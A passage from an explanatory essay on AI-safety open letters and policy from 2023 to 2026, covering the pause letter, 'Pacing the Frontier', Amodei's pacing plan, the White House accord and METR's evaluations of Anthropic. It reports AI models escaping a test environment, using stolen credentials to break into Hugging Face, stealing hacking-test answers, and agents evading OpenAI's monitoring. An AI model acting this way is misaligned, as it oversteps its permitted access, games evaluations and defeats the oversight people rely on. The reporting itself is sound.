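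The pause letter's connection to the Senate hearing that May is weaker. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who had signed the letter, testified beside Altman, and senators asked about a pause. But ChatGPT had gained around a hundred million users in a few months, which was reason enough for a hearing. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect them against theft. The White House had begun meeting company heads in early May, before the extinction statement came out, and none of the promises involved slowing down.

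The best evidence of influence comes from Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The day after the extinction statement appeared, he wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". A week later he announced a summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech in late October, days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. Von der Leyen had also quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

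Sunak's interest predated the statement. In April his government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and on 24 May he had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, six days before the Center for AI Safety published their signatures. He may have learned more from those conversations than from the one-sentence statement, but the statement let him tell the public that hundreds of experts agreed with him. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to slow its development.

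### Why experts signed, and whether they distracted people

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the first hundred signers of the pause letter why they had signed. Few of those who answered feared that AI would soon wipe out humanity. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much if it did. They worried about how fast companies were competing, and they wanted to start a public discussion. The letter did start one, though almost any letter that newspapers cover would do the same.

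The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a paper by Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, Gebru and three of her co-authors objected that the letter had misused their work. They argued that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and pictures.

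The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but it is little guide to ministers and legislators, who have limited time for hearings. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, argued in a speech in London that an old man who lost his healthcare because of a faulty algorithm faced an existential threat. She evidently thought her hosts had defined the problem too narrowly.

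### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen people made a much smaller demand. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. In "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" they asked AI companies for four promises:

- to let staff criticise the company over risks;
- to give them an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and to regulators;
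- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to punish anyone who went public after the other channels had failed.

They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them broke no law.

OpenAI had begun to concede the first point before the letter came out. In May the news site Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had earned unless they promised never to criticise the company, and OpenAI dropped the condition within days. DeepMind's terms still banned criticism for life when Sofia Liguori published them in 2026.

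California turned part of the demand into law in September 2025. The statute requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel. It also bars frontier developers from punishing a safety employee who tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee need not show that the company broke a law, which fills the gap the thirteen had described. But the statute covers only people whose job includes managing serious safety risks, and it does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

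The close match suggests that the letter helped, though the scandal over OpenAI's shares pointed legislators towards the same remedy. Congress has been slower. Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill on AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but the United States still had no AI-specific safety laws in September 2026, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute made a far broader demand in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work) until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, among them Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, so the statement worked more like a petition than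 an expert letter. No government adopted the ban. Almost a year later, Garekar found a ban on superintelligent AI among several loose proposals in Congress.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI doing much of the work of designing and training its successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

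If AI development accelerates, a safety review could take longer than building a new generation of models. Suppose one generation takes twelve months to build, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The following generations would take eight months, then a little over five, three and a half, and about two and a half. A three-month safety review would fit easily into the first of these periods but take longer than the last. Shortages of chips or electricity could prevent this acceleration, and the signers admitted that its size was hard to predict.

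"Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to "support an international effort" and help create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not yet call for a slowdown. The signers argued that industry and governments might one day need extra time to improve security and oversight, but that competition kept any single company or country from slowing alone. The 2023 letter had demanded a pause that nobody could verify, and three years later the new letter sought the means to verify and enforce one.

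The request was deliberately modest, and the signers did not all want the same thing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, one of OpenAI's founders, hoped the laboratories would begin designing the tools before the government got involved. The text never specified the tools, which made it easier to sign but also means an official could do very little and still claim to have met the request.

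The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later. The twenty signers the organisers listed first were unusually senior.

| Employer | Among the first twenty | Most senior signers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders |
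| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Nobody in this group worked for Musk's xAI or for the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses most warnings about AI.

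A security breach shortly before the letter had alarmed many people in the industry. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had escaped from an internal test environment. According to Nolan, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its tests had caused it. The signers did not mention the incident, but it gave reporters and officials a concrete reason to take the letter seriously.

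### A letter with the employers' support

Employees who protested against Maven or the Pentagon contracts were trying to overrule their managers, but this time many managers agreed with the employees. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, Stan reported. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and he had discussed pacing tools with the White House himself.

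The signers therefore had excellent access to officials but almost no bargaining power, so they depended on persuading the government. They did not threaten to stop work, and a threat would have hurt companies already on their side. Cross had warned that experts lose authority when their aim seems to come from something other than their expertise, and these experts worked for companies that stood to gain or lose billions from any rule.

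Their employers also sent mixed signals. On 24 July, four days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had backed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter that Huang organised. It supported open models, which anyone can download and modify by changing their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Supporters argue that open models help defenders find security flaws and that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just released an open model, Kimi K3, that performed about as well as the best American ones.

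OpenAI could support both letters without contradicting itself, because a government might pace only the most dangerous models and leave others open. But the two aims conflict for frontier models. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a later slowdown would not affect that model. The executives who supported both ideas had not explained which models they would pace and which they would leave open.

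The government had also begun working on oversight of frontier models before the letter came out. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to submit new models for review. That same month, officials used export controls to block two Anthropic models temporarily because they feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August, a week after the letter, the White House discussed its plan for vetting models with the companies but refused to publish it. Axios had reported that the plan was nearly finished when the letter came out, so the letter did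 not cause it.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had pursued a goal with fanatical devotion in the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

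His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check its safety practices and watch how it trained models, much as bank supervisors in some countries already work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

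Amodei had thought the 2023 proposal made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he now thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. This fairly answers people who accuse him of changing his mind. It also exposes a weakness in his plan, since a company that keeps learning from its newest model will always have a reason to build another.

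When Amodei introduced his plan, he linked to the July letter and borrowed its title. He had signed the letter himself, so it can't have persuaded him, but it showed that more than a thousand colleagues supported the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, cited the signatures as evidence of broad backing within the industry.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. He also said he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said they agreed. Until then, company heads had usually signed non-binding statements about risk.

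### Trump, Sacks and Johnson

Trump rejected the idea the next day. Speaking at his golf resort in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said that the United States led China in AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he called the warnings a hoax in a phone call to a conference where Huang was speaking. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but the leaders' call for regulation could equally suggest that they were frightened.

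David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attacked their motives. He wrote that if their unreleased models were so frightening, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of fearing lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. He also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals.

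Sacks was right that any company can slow its own work. But companies needed permission to slow down together, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei had asked for an exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety, and the administration was in a position to help them get it.

The charge of self-interest is stronger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve its lead. The inspection system could also burden small rivals, few of which could pay for anything similar. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on it over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering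 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

But Amodei's later proposals do not fit Sacks's theory about lawsuits. A company that mainly feared liability would ask for a law that protected it from claims once it had followed the rules. In November Amodei argued instead that companies that obeyed a new safety law should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, and that states should stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Motives also don't determine whether the danger is real, so Karpf preferred public regulation to leaving the matter to either Amodei or his rivals.

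Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the most substantial objection. He told CNN that there should be no moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. A simple calculation supports his objection if only one country slows down. If American companies are a year ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead disappears in two years. A three-month lead would disappear in six months.

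The July signers, however, had asked for an international effort and wanted to prepare the tools before deciding whether to use them. The United States could develop ways to monitor large computing centres or verify training runs without slowing any project. Johnson's argument would apply again if Washington decided to use those tools and China refused to take part. Amodei's answer was to tighten export controls on advanced chips, which would slow China as well and leave American companies more room for caution.

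### A one-page accord

On 29 September, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

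Basu presented the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. Its promise of outside evaluators closely resembles the first step in Amodei's essay, published seventeen days earlier, so the essay probably influenced the accord's contents. The July letter influenced it less directly, if at all. The letter's signers wanted the government to help create tools for slowing the whole industry, but the accord left each company to police itself and did not mention a slower pace. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as he had told them to do.

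The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their word. The obvious body to do this is the Commerce Department's testing centre. It is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump has ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend about forty times the centre's budget on evaluation each year.

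The centre also has little independence. In April the government dismissed its director within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently started reporting informally to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people hope this closeness will bring the centre money and influence, but an agency that has to decide when AI is advancing too fast needs to be able to publish findings the president dislikes, and Trump had already called such findings a hoax.

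He did commission a report on AI's risks. It will come from the council that Sacks co-chairs.

### China, Congress and Britain

The United States and China also made some progress. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The channel can stop the two governments from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but it does not let either country see how fast the other is training models, which a joint slowdown would require. In early October Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He met Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

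The November midterm elections may matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. It still thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though Trump could veto it.

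Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, has come closest to endorsing the letter's central concern. On 30 November he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The heads of the leading AI companies had already been warning about self-improving AI for months when he spoke, so his warning does not show that the letter influenced him.

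| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence of a link to the July letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 August | White House discusses its secret vetting plan with companies | None: work began earlier |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his plan | Direct: he links to the letter, which he had signed |
| September | United States and China announce an incident channel | Timing only |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Indirect, through Amodei's essay |
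| 15 October | Anthropic admits evaluators from METR | Indirect: Anthropic cites the essay and the accord |
| November | Democrats win Congress | Timing only |
| 30 November | Burnham proposes a compact | Shared subject and timing |

### Have the companies kept their promises?

Anthropic acted quickly on the promise that was easiest to check. It announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, six days after the essay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun working with employee-like access. Six METR employees received equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access was not enough without expertise and tests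 that others could repeat.

METR's first results show both the value of this access and its limits. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. At that rate, models advance as much during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months.

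METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. That was two weeks before the July letter, whose signers wrote only that the companies believed they could be close.

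Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular deletion. A public agency with the legal power to see the evidence could reduce this problem if it were independent of both Anthropic and the White House.

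It is less clear that OpenAI has matched Anthropic. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its AI agents, and in October METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid detection. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. But the test covered the system as it was in July, before Altman made his promise, and a three-week test is much less than a permanent team inside the company.

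Neither company promised a particular speed in September. OpenAI shelved one model that month after it did badly in safety tests, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, and released a later model in November. Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, a definition that allows rapid progress if the safety work keeps up.

In November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, and argued that a leading company could pull its competitors towards safer practices.

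Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported keeping companies liable and letting states go further, but rejected the argument that a company should stay in front to set a good example. He argued that doing so also makes everyone else hurry to catch up, and he considered even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Amodei conceded that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one.
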